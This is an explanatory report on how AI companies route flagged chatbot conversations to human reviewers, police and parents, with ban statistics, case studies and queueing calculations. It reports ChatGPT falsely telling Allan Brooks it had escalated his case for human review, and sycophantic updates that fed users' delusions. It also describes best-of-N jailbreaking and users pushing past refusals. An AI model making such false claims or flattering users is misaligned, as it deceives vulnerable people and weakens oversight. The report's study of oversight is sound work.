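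| Google Cloud | Authorised Google employees | Up to 90 days for flagged prompts | Customers who opt out or have an exempt contract |
| Microsoft Azure | Authorised Microsoft employees | Up to 30 days, as of February 2025 | Approved customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | AWS reviewers | Up to 30 days | Eligible customers, until the end of 2026 |

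Large customers can negotiate an exemption from human review much more easily than members of the public can. One good reason for these exemptions is that a bank or hospital may have legal duties to keep its data from outsiders. But a large customer may also run an app for thousands of ordinary people, who probably don't know which contract governs their messages.

### Monitors and account review for biological and cyber misuse

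Companies usually give more detail about human review when the danger is a biological weapon or a cyberattack. System cards tend to describe a similar arrangement, in which a fast classifier picks out traffic on the dangerous subject and a slower model checks whether an answer would help an attacker. Software can block the answer immediately. People then examine accounts that keep triggering the monitors and decide whether to ban them.

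With Fable 5, for example, software can block a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions, according to Forrester. That is still too much traffic for people to read in full, and much of it presumably comes from students, scientists and security staff doing ordinary work.

The later review of accounts can reveal patterns that a single message wouldn't show. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. An espionage campaign may consist of many small requests that each look like routine programming. If a company discards every message after answering it, neither its software nor its reviewers can connect the requests.

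A reviewer still needs to know who is making the requests. A security team testing its employer's network may send requests similar to those of a criminal breaking into it. Reviewers at an AI company can see the requests but may not know whether the employer ordered a test.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, designed with more than 100 businesses, that lets customers review their own flags. The customer can store the data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's software searches it for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and for signs of stolen login details. The flags go to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to look at them. Anthropic acknowledges that a person adds value by "confirming real misuse and clearing false positives", but many customers in regulated industries told it that this person had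 to be one of their own employees. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the announcement on 1 September. Eligible businesses can use Fable without data retention while they wait for the scheme.

OpenAI uses Private Safety Processing for customers with strict privacy requirements. OpenAI's staff receive only an alert's category and severity, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal a decision.

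Both schemes should work well when an outsider has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to catch the thief. They are weaker when the customer itself is responsible for the misuse, because the flag then goes to people who don't want to act on it. Anthropic limits this risk by restricting who is eligible, and *Covered Models* says that real-time classifiers and Anthropic's enforcement systems still apply to businesses using Fable without retention. OpenAI can go further and withdraw a customer's privacy terms for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep flagged content and have people read it, but it must first notify the customer in writing, which would also alert a dishonest customer.

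### How many bans, and how many mistakes

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the number of appeals and the number of bans it reverses. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from its *System Trust and Reporting*, and earlier figures come from its previous reports under the same programme. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
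|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and received 35,000 appeals.

Anthropic's bans jumped sharply in 2026, to about 63,000 accounts a day, so software almost certainly made most of the decisions. Most of the banned users probably weren't dangerous. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists signing up from an unsupported country among the grounds for a ban, alongside repeated violations of the usage policy. Anthropic doesn't break down the total by reason or explain the increase. Its report already mentioned bans for breaking the rules on supported regions by the second half of 2025, so a broader definition of a ban doesn't explain the jump.

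The rise in successful appeals could mean that the software became less accurate, that Anthropic became more lenient, or that it banned a different mix of people. About 3.5 per cent of banned users appealed in the latest period, almost the same as in the previous one, so there is no sign that many more people appealed just in case it worked.

These figures give only a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. If the 42,000 reversals were right, at least 0.4 per cent of all bans were mistaken. If the users who didn't appeal had as good a case as those who did, about 1.2 million bans were mistaken. That is probably much too high, because a spammer with hundreds of accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent users will have switched to another chatbot instead of appealing. To get a better estimate, Anthropic would have to review a random sample of all bans, including those that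 nobody appealed.

Appeals also reveal nothing about the opposite mistake. A dangerous user whose flag a reviewer wrongly dismissed won't write in to complain.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no comparable worldwide totals. OpenAI does report figures for the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires companies to disclose how they moderate content, including their use of automated tools and human moderators. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that several actions on one piece of content are counted separately and that the suspension figures include warnings, so those figures don't show how many users were banned.

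The companies count child sexual abuse material more consistently, because US law requires them to report it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for images without a known match. Only 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers, where detection depends more on what a conversation means than on whether it contains a known file. The figures don't show how many reports a person checked before the company sent them.

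### What never enters the queue

Reviewers find only the problems that the company looks for or that somebody reports. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. They weren't yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article.

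In March, people began emailing Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders to say that ChatGPT had understood them as no person ever had and had explained mysteries of the universe. These emails were one of the first warnings, and Altman forwarded them to colleagues and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this was how the company became aware of the new behaviour.

Some employees had noticed a related problem by talking to the model themselves, before it showed up in any review queue. Before an update in April, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found a new version too eager to flatter users and prolong the conversation. The company released it anyway because it had performed well on other measures, then withdrew it within days when users complained. Its replacement was also sycophantic, though less so.

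The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI later began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm. It also estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 per cent of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An empty review queue for this kind of harm would have seemed reassuring before anyone looked for it.

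Other conversations stay out of the queue because of the customer's terms of use. Under zero data retention, the AI company doesn't keep the customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers can still check each message during processing, but a reviewer normally has nothing to read later. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. If the man with the rifle were using a small firm's app under these terms, the firm's staff might be the only people able to read the conversation.

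Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. Private Safety Processing doesn't change anything for people using ChatGPT directly because, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, zero retention was never available on the consumer plans.

Conversations with downloadable models can bypass the provider's review. Someone who runs one on their own computer doesn't send the conversation to the developer, and has no account for the developer to close. The model may still refuse a dangerous request because of its training, but a skilled user can retrain it to comply. The rules for these models can be looser even in the cloud. For example, AWS's policy of retaining flagged traffic from OpenAI's models doesn't apply to gpt-oss-120b and three other downloadable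 ones.

Nobody has published a figure for how much AI use falls outside human review in these ways. Much of it is probably ordinary office work. But people with something to hide have a reason to prefer a private model, so this use may not be representative of AI use overall.

### The Allan Brooks case

Users may believe that a person is reviewing their conversation when nobody is. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in the Toronto area, was having a long series of conversations with ChatGPT, which told him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. It also encouraged him to contact government agencies. His delusion lasted nearly a month. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI safety worker, analyses the transcripts, which run to more than a million words.

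When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review. When Brooks questioned this, the chatbot insisted that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag and that it had manually raised another. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it said the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

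ChatGPT had made all of this up. It couldn't send a conversation to a reviewer, and it couldn't see whether any other software had flagged one. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler by email.

Adler also found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so tools that could detect at least part of the problem existed. But a classifier's score leads to human review only if the company has decided to send that kind of case to reviewers, and OpenAI wasn't yet searching for psychological distress.

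The false reassurance could itself have done harm, because a user who thinks a specialist team has the case may not report it anywhere else. Brooks persisted and wrote to OpenAI's support team about a "deeply troubling experience" that had seriously affected him, offering full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing what it remembered.

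Brooks wrote again, asking for immediate escalation to the safety or legal team, and received general advice about chatbots making mistakes. He sent a third message with files of excerpts attached, but again got no answer that addressed the details. He had done what the reporting system requires of a user but had no sign that his evidence had reached anyone with the authority to act.

Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, whose support staff receive a huge number of questions and often aren't equipped to help people in crisis. Hiring and training enough of them would be expensive. His advice on the false claims is much cheaper to follow. He recommends giving the chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly.

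## Warnings to police, parents and trusted contacts

Brooks wanted someone at OpenAI to read his conversation and act on it. When reviewers do act, they mostly warn the user or close the account. In a few cases OpenAI also warns someone else, usually the police or a parent.

Such a warning is hard to take back. The man who asked about the rifle can appeal if OpenAI wrongly closes his account, but if it wrongly reports him to the police, officers may have searched his home before anyone notices the mistake. However, his former colleagues may die if he means what he wrote and the company doesn't warn anyone.

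### The threshold in 2025

OpenAI published its rule on referrals to the police in August 2025. As Gizmodo described it, a reviewer who considered a user an imminent threat to others could report that person but didn't have to. The rule didn't cover suicide, and OpenAI wrote at the time that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

"Imminent" is a strict standard. The man with the rifle could be dangerous for months before he picks a day to attack, and until then a reviewer could reasonably decide that he doesn't meet it.

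Therapists faced this problem long before chatbots. In 1969 a student at the University of California told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The campus police detained him at the psychologist's request but soon let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 California's supreme court ruled that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

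In some ways, a reviewer at an AI company has a harder job than that psychologist, who had met the patient and could ask him questions. The reviewer has only the text and may not know who the victim would be. A referral can also fail, as it did in that case, where the police knew about the patient and still didn't prevent the killing.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had applied a similar threshold two months before it published its rule. In June 2025, after staff debated Jesse Van Rootselaar's flagged account, management chose to close it without telling the Canadian police. The attack in Tumbler Ridge took place in February 2026.

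The Wall Street Journal's *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (2026) later analysed the shooter's chats with ChatGPT and found that in dozens of them the shooter had planned violence and had role-played or imagined mass shootings. The shooter also pushed past ChatGPT's refusals. *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Dupré, 2026) reports that an investigation by the magazine Mother Jones found the discussions of mass violence had gone on for months. Dupré also accuses the chatbot of giving the shooter detailed help.

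The model refused some requests, but a persistent user got around the refusals, so its trained behaviour failed at least in part. The next layer worked, because the software flagged the account and the flag reached people.

The reason a warning fails to go out matters for any argument about human review. The dangerous conversation may never come to anyone's attention. The software may flag it, but a reviewer may open it too late. Or someone may consider the case in time and make the wrong decision.

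OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge case was a failure of judgement. Its staff discussed the case eight months before the attack, so they had plenty of time to make a phone call. A larger team or a shorter queue wouldn't have changed the outcome. This conclusion needs some caution, because the journalists who read the chats already knew about the attack, and the employees who debated the case in June may not have read all the same material.

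It's less clear whose judgement was wrong. The employees may have applied the threshold correctly if they saw no plan, in which case the fault lay with whoever set it so high. But they misapplied it if they saw the planning that The Wall Street Journal later found.

Lawsuits over the attack offer another explanation. They allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, rejected recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the reviewers judged the danger correctly and colleagues with other responsibilities overruled them. Better training for reviewers would not fix that. The company would have to give them, or someone else independent of its public relations, the authority to alert the police.

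By early September 2026, 30 new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge had brought the number of consumer harm suits against OpenAI to more than 50 (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*).

### Looser criteria

In April 2026, two months after the attack, OpenAI described a more flexible standard. It said that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and that a user may pose such a risk without explicitly discussing the target, means and timing of an attack.

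The new wording is looser in most respects. In the Van Rootselaar case, OpenAI had looked for a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm". It now looks for a risk, which someone can pose without having a plan, and the harm no longer has to be serious and physical. But the change from "or" to "and" makes the standard stricter if read literally, since a credible threat with no date would no longer qualify. The sentence about target, means and timing suggests that OpenAI doesn't intend that reading.

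A user who imagines mass shootings in dozens of chats but never mentions a date seems to be someone the new criteria should cover. But the criteria don't guarantee a referral, because staff still have to decide whether the risk is credible, and they were divided on that question in June 2025.

Looser criteria also lead reviewers to refer more people who would not have attacked anyone. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 conversations about violence, and 10 of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, they refer 20 users to the police, including 4 future attackers and 16 people who will not attack anyone. Under a looser rule, they refer 100, including 7 future attackers and 93 people who will not.

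| | Strict rule | Looser rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Other people referred | 16 | 93 | 77 |
| Future attackers missed | 6 | 3 | −3 |

These numbers are invented, but any real change of threshold involves a similar trade-off. Here the company sends the police to 77 more people who would never have hurt anyone, to report 3 more who would. That is about 26 mistaken referrals for each additional correct one. Many people would accept this if each correct referral saved several lives, but the police may not be able to stop everyone they hear about. If they stop one attacker in five, the company makes about 128 more mistaken referrals for each additional attack prevented.

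OpenAI doesn't explain who makes the final decision on a referral, or whether an executive can still overrule the investigators and the experts who advise them.

OpenAI doesn't promise to warn the police within a particular time either. It aims to cut off a user's access "immediately" once it has found an offence that warrants a ban, but this aim covers only the time after someone has reached that decision. If a user wrote something alarming on Monday and a reviewer didn't get to it until Thursday, OpenAI would still meet its aim by closing the account within a minute of the reviewer's decision.

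OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October 2026, mostly to ChatGPT. The chatbot will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, even when that information is available elsewhere online. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), it won't reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker obtained them. These limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and novelists will lose some useful answers, but neither the model nor a reviewer will have to work out whether users are telling the truth about who they are.

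If a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, the chatbot will also become more cautious with information that someone could misuse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that OpenAI doesn't define these signs. The company acknowledges it is still working out how to recognise them reliably and when to intervene.

### Two referrals a day

OpenAI also said in its October announcement that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or just over two a day. Rijo noted that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the looser criteria made. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to or how many concerned threats against a particular person.

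Governments can ask OpenAI for a user's data, and they can mark a request as an emergency. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. OpenAI made over seven times that many referrals in three months. The comparison is rough because the periods differ and the categories don't match exactly, but the company now appears to start most of the urgent contact itself.

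The judgement of OpenAI's reviewers matters more when the company makes a referral to the police than when the police ask it for data. Police who ask for data usually have a suspect and some evidence already, whereas the conversation may be the only evidence behind a referral.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities said he had spent about two months telling ChatGPT how he might murder his son, aged eight, and attack the police. OpenAI passed information about him to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

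If the farmer really intended to kill the child, this is about as good a result as a referral can have, because the child is alive and the authorities are watching the father. But the farmer's lawyer denies any guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The objection is reasonable, because the meaning of a violent sentence can depend on whether the user volunteered it, was answering a chatbot's question, or was continuing a story the chatbot had started. OpenAI tells its reviewers to consider the surrounding conversation, and a court would need it for the same reason.

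This referral also can't be one of the 200 that the company was describing. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so OpenAI must have made the referral before the third quarter began.

The second report concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Other arrests have followed human review, including one in Florida in October 2026 after a review at Anthropic. These cases show that a reviewer's decision can lead to police action soon enough to be useful. They can't show how often this happens, because companies and journalists have little reason to publicise a referral that led to nothing.

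### When reviewers read the warning too late

Even a well-judged warning can't prevent harm if it comes after the event. In autumn 2026, an investigation by the Observer and Tortoise found that OpenAI's review of disturbing conversations had a months-long backlog. The team has to search millions of messages, according to the Pulitzer Center, which carries the story. Sarah, a former reviewer, felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

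According to the investigation, reviewers opened one conversation about a planned school shooting only after the date of the planned attack. The software had flagged the right conversation, and the reviewer may well have made the right decision about it, but the review came too late for the police to prevent an attack.

The investigation also found that OpenAI had no round-the-clock cover, which can cause delays even without a backlog. If a team works office hours and a user announces an attack at six on Friday evening, nobody will see the message until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours later. Hiring more people for the same shifts would clear a backlog sooner but would not shorten that gap.

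Sources put the size of the team at between 12 and 60 people, but no figure has been confirmed. The sources may have counted different groups, since the people who first open a flag and the investigators who handle escalations could be on separate teams.

OpenAI doesn't publish review times, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay in the school shooting case was typical. The case does show that when a threat has a date, flagging it for human review isn't enough unless the review happens before then.

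A rule that allows referrals only for imminent threats limits them to the cases where slow review does the most damage. If the queue takes months, most of those threats will have passed or been carried out before anyone applies the rule. A company with a slow queue would do better to refer people earlier, on weaker signs, but it would then make more mistaken referrals.

### The Raine complaint

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American high school student, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. In a 40-page complaint against OpenAI and Sam Altman, reviewed by the newsletter AI Humanist, his parents allege that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI's software flagged many of his messages for self-harm and that no person ever intervened.

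OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 response to the suit. It argued that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged Adam to seek help, and that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards.

The parents' claim about the flags and OpenAI's claim about the advice could both be true. Software can give a message a high score for self-harm, and the chatbot can suggest a helpline, without anyone seeing the conversation. OpenAI's argument about what the model did therefore doesn't address the complaint that nobody read the flags.

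The likely reason nobody did is that OpenAI's investigators, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported, weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm. OpenAI had built a way to score this kind of danger but hadn't arranged for people to respond to it, so even if the software did flag the messages, no one was due to review them.

A reviewer who read Adam's messages in April might not have been able to do much. They would have had no established way of reaching his parents, because OpenAI introduced parental alerts only that autumn, and even in August the company was still not referring self-harm cases to the police.

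### Telling parents and friends

OpenAI has since created ways to warn people who know the user.

| Who gets the warning | What prompts it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Parents with a linked account | Possible signs of acute distress | Since autumn 2025 |
| Parents with a linked account | OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence | Since July 2026 |
| Parents with a linked account | OpenAI pauses the account for repeated discussion of violence | In development in October 2026 |
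| An adult user's trusted contact | The user may need additional support | Announced in April 2026 |

A parent and a teenager have to link their accounts before the parent can receive alerts. Parents can't read the conversations, and an alert contains only the information they need to keep the teenager safe. This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but it can leave a parent who receives an alert knowing little about what is wrong.

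Parents can receive alerts only if they have linked their account to their teenager's, which leaves a large gap. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the company automatically puts users into the teenage version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. That makes the chatbot stricter, but it doesn't tell OpenAI who the parents are, so parents who have never set up the controls get no alerts. These may often be the parents who pay the least attention to what their teenagers do online.

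Unlike the alert about distress, the alert about a deactivated account goes out after OpenAI has found a violation and closed the account, so the parent learns of a decision that a person or software has already made. Without this alert, a ban would leave an angry teenager at home with the same grievance and nobody else aware of it. The planned alert for paused accounts would reach parents before OpenAI had decided on a ban.

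A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less harm than a mistaken referral to the police, because a worried conversation at home is less harmful than a police raid. OpenAI can therefore alert parents on weaker evidence than it would need to contact the police. But if a parent is the cause of a teenager's distress, an alert could make the home more dangerous. A reviewer who reads the conversation before the alert is sent might notice this.

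These alerts matter more if the chatbot can't reliably protect teenagers by itself. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas after extensive testing. When the model misses the danger or responds badly to it, a parent may be the only other person who can help that evening.

In April 2026, OpenAI announced a trusted contact feature for adults. A user chooses someone to receive a notification if the user seems to need more support. OpenAI developed the idea with its network of physicians and its council on well-being. The announcement included no time limit for reviewing a case or sending the notification.

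Warning a trusted contact has a big advantage over warning the police, because the user has agreed to it in advance. The contact may also know things that a reviewer couldn't learn from the text, such as whether the user has just lost a job or always talks that way. But users have to set the feature up while they are well enough to think of it, and the loneliest may have nobody to name. The feature is also better suited to suicidal thoughts than to plans for violence, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to nominate a contact who would report them.

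### The privacy objection

The users who were angry about the August 2025 announcement had reason to worry about safety as well as embarrassment. People tell a chatbot things that they haven't told anyone else, including violent or suicidal thoughts that they will never act on. If they expect a stranger to read those thoughts and perhaps call the police, some will stop sharing them. The chatbot then can't try to calm them or suggest a helpline, and reviewers don't see messages that might have warned them of danger.

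The 77 people whom the police visit unnecessarily are the most obviously harmed, but many more users may hear about those visits and become more guarded. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many would. If this happens often, mistaken referrals do more harm than the earlier table suggests.

The objection is stronger when a referral crosses a border. In the Brazilian case, an American company gave information about a foreign user to an American agency, which gave it to the user's government. Few people would object when a child's life may be at stake. But police forces vary widely in how they treat suspects, and some governments regard peaceful opposition as a threat of violence. Because OpenAI doesn't list the countries that receive its referrals, outsiders can't check how it handles such cases.

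OpenAI replies that it limits what reviewers can see and seldom tells anyone else. It takes advice from civil liberties experts as well as from psychologists and law enforcement specialists. In October it also argued that AI companies have to work with the police, families and mental health professionals, who bring "critical authority, context and real-world reach". On this view, a referral only passes on what OpenAI has seen, and people who can visit the user and ask questions decide what to do.

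This is a fair description of how a referral ought to work, but the difference may not matter to the person who spends 54 days in custody. The description also leaves out how often the reviewers are wrong. OpenAI could answer much of the objection by publishing how many referrals the police judged unfounded, if it can get that information from them.

For now, most of the pressure on OpenAI is to report users to the police. Its decision not to report Van Rootselaar led to dozens of lawsuits and a public apology from its chief executive. A mistaken referral might frighten one user, who may never find out why the police came. Reviewers and managers who remember Tumbler Ridge will probably report more of the doubtful cases, regardless of the written criteria.

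## How many reviewers a given volume of flags requires

Reviewers need time to judge doubtful cases well, and a company can work out roughly how much of that time it has to pay for:

*reviewers = flags per week × minutes per flag ÷ productive minutes per reviewer per week*

Productive minutes are those a reviewer spends on flags, not on breaks, training, meetings or counselling. A reviewer with 1,800 productive minutes (30 hours) in a 40-hour week who spends 10 minutes on each flag gets through 180 flags a week. The 30 hours and the 10 minutes are assumptions, since OpenAI doesn't publish its own figures.

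### 1.8 million people a week

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that around 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still holds, about 1.8 million people have such conversations each week, and reading one case for each of them would take 10,000 reviewers, each handling 180 cases a week.

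Reported figures for the size of OpenAI's team range from 12 to 60 reviewers. A team of 60 could read 10,800 cases a week, or 0.6 per cent of the total, while a team of 12 could read 0.12 per cent.

The 1.8 million figure is uncertain. OpenAI warned that its estimate might change materially as its methods improved and its users changed. It's also an estimate of people at risk, and a real classifier would miss some of them and flag some people who aren't at risk. Many of the same people presumably appear each week, and a reviewer who already knows a case may need less than 10 minutes.

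The time per case matters just as much. The Kenyan labellers had between two and eight minutes per passage, depending on whose figures are right. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) simulated the review of tweets and assumed that a moderator reads 100 an hour. Three moderators read each tweet, so each tweet takes 1.8 minutes of work. Reading several evenings of conversation with a chatbot would take much longer.

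| Minutes per case (assumed) | Reviewers needed for 1.8 million cases | Share that 60 reviewers could read |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 30,000 | 0.2% |

A team of 60 can't read most of these conversations at any plausible speed, and OpenAI doesn't claim that people read them all. Most of these users probably gain more from a good reply and a crisis line that evening than from a reviewer reading the chat days later.

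### One threat in a million

Credible threats of violence are much rarer than signs of suicidal thinking. Suppose one user in a million makes such a threat in a week, or 1,200 threats in total. Suppose also that the classifier has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent, a hundredth of the rate in the earlier example of 100,000 conversations.

The classifier then flags 1,140 real threats and about 120,000 harmless users, so its precision is about 0.9 per cent. The company needs about 670 reviewers to read these flags. Seven could read all the real threats, and the others are needed only because of the false alarms.

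The assumed threat rate may be much too high. OpenAI made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week, while the estimate assumes 1,200 threats a week. The company may be referring only a small share of credible threats, or there may be far fewer threats than assumed. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI gave no breakdown of its figure. Even if there were only 15 real threats a week, the company would need 667 reviewers instead of 673, because false alarms make up nearly all the work.

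The precision of social media moderation is therefore a poor guide to threat detection. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers read posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7 per cent of a random sample to be unsafe, compared with 83.7 per cent of posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already labelled. If 2.7 per cent of ChatGPT's users were making threats, the hypothetical classifier above would have a precision of more than 99 per cent with no improvement to the software.

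### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold would reduce the work but miss more threats. The figures below are invented, apart from the number of users.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags per week | Threats the classifier misses | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.001% | 12,840 | 360 | 71 |
| Medium | 95% | 0.01% | 121,140 | 60 | 673 |
| Low | 99% | 0.1% | 1,201,188 | 12 | 6,673 |

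Lowering the threshold from high to medium requires about 600 more reviewers and catches 300 more threats a week, or about two reviewers per additional threat. Lowering it from medium to low requires another 6,000 reviewers and catches 48 more threats a week, or 125 reviewers per additional threat. A company could reasonably make the first change and not the second.

That comparison assumes the company hires everyone it needs. If it has only 60 reviewers, who read flags in the order they arrive and never reach the rest, they find fewer threats when the threshold is lower. At the high threshold they read 84 per cent of the flags and find about 707 threats a week. At the medium threshold they read 9 per cent and find 102, and at the low one they find about 11. The classifier flags more of the threats at a lower threshold, but it also flags many more harmless users, who take up nearly all the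 reviewers' time.

Pressure after a tragedy tends to lower thresholds. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that when its systems failed to block harmful content, it was usually because a classifier had underestimated the severity, and that OpenAI was adjusting its thresholds in response. Software can easily handle the extra automatic blocking that results from a lower threshold, but if the same score also sends conversations to human reviewers, they have more to read.

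### How a wait builds up

Suppose flags arrive at a rate of *a* per week and reviewers clear *c* per week, with *a* greater than *c*. The backlog grows by *a − c* every week, so after *t* weeks it contains *(a − c) × t* flags. A new flag has to wait until the reviewers have cleared all of those, at *c* per week:

*wait ≈ (a/c − 1) × t*

This assumes the queue starts empty, the rates stay constant, and reviewers take the oldest flag first and never discard any. For example, 60 reviewers clear 10,800 flags a week while 16,200 arrive, so *a/c* is 1.5. After 26 weeks they have a backlog of 140,400 flags, and a new flag waits 13 weeks for review.

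A team that receives 25 per cent more flags than it can clear will have a 13-week wait after a year, so the months-long backlog reported at OpenAI could have come from a modest shortage of staff.

Hiring enough people to match the arrivals stops the backlog from growing but doesn't remove it. If the company in the example expands its team from 60 to 90, the reviewers can clear 16,200 flags a week, the same number that arrive. Each new flag still has 140,400 old ones ahead of it, so it waits almost nine weeks. Even with 120 reviewers, clearing the backlog would take another half a year. A company in this position might do better to read the newest flags first, or to discard old ones that no longer matter, though some of the users behind the old flags may still be dangerous.

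Waits can also become long when the team has slightly more capacity than it needs on average, because flags arrive unevenly and reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, a flag sent to a single reviewer waits on average *u ÷ (1 − u)* times the average length of a review, where *u* is the share of working time the reviewer is busy. The table shows average waits in working time when reviews take 10 minutes on average and vary randomly in length.

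| Share of time busy | One reviewer alone | 60 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 minutes | A few seconds |
| 95% | 3 hours 10 minutes | About 2 minutes |
| 99% | 16½ hours | About 15 minutes |

A large team copes much better because a reviewer is nearly always about to finish a case. The advantage disappears if the company divides the team into specialists. If only one of 60 reviewers reads Portuguese, threats in Portuguese wait as long as they would for a reviewer working alone.

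Sudden surges are harder to absorb than ordinary ups and downs. Suppose a widely reported shooting leads twice as many users as usual to discuss attacks for one week, and flags double. A team that normally uses 95 per cent of its capacity ends that week with a backlog equal to 90 per cent of its weekly capacity. It has only 5 per cent to spare, so it needs 18 weeks to catch up. A team that normally uses 80 per cent needs three weeks. Reviewers who are idle in a normal week keep the wait short after a surge, though a manager may be tempted to cut them.

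### Putting the worst cases first

A team that can't read every flag can read the most serious ones first. This also removes much of the harm from a low threshold, because the extra flags with low scores go to the bottom of the list.

The best evidence that ranking helps comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who took samples from all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Across eight languages, trained native speakers judged an average of 0.29 per cent of tweets to be hateful. No classifier could reliably separate these from the rest, largely because so many other tweets were rude without attacking a protected group. But about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2 per cent of classifier scores, so moderators who read only those tweets would find hate at about 16 times the rate they would at random.

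Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators reviewing tweets in an order based on each tweet's classifier score and its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. With the staff numbers that Twitter (now X) reported in 2023, moderation prevented an average of 24.5 per cent of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could greatly reduce this engagement in German, while Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Arabic had more tweets to check, and the classifiers performed less well on them. A company that divides reviewers between languages by number of users alone could therefore leave some users with very little protection.

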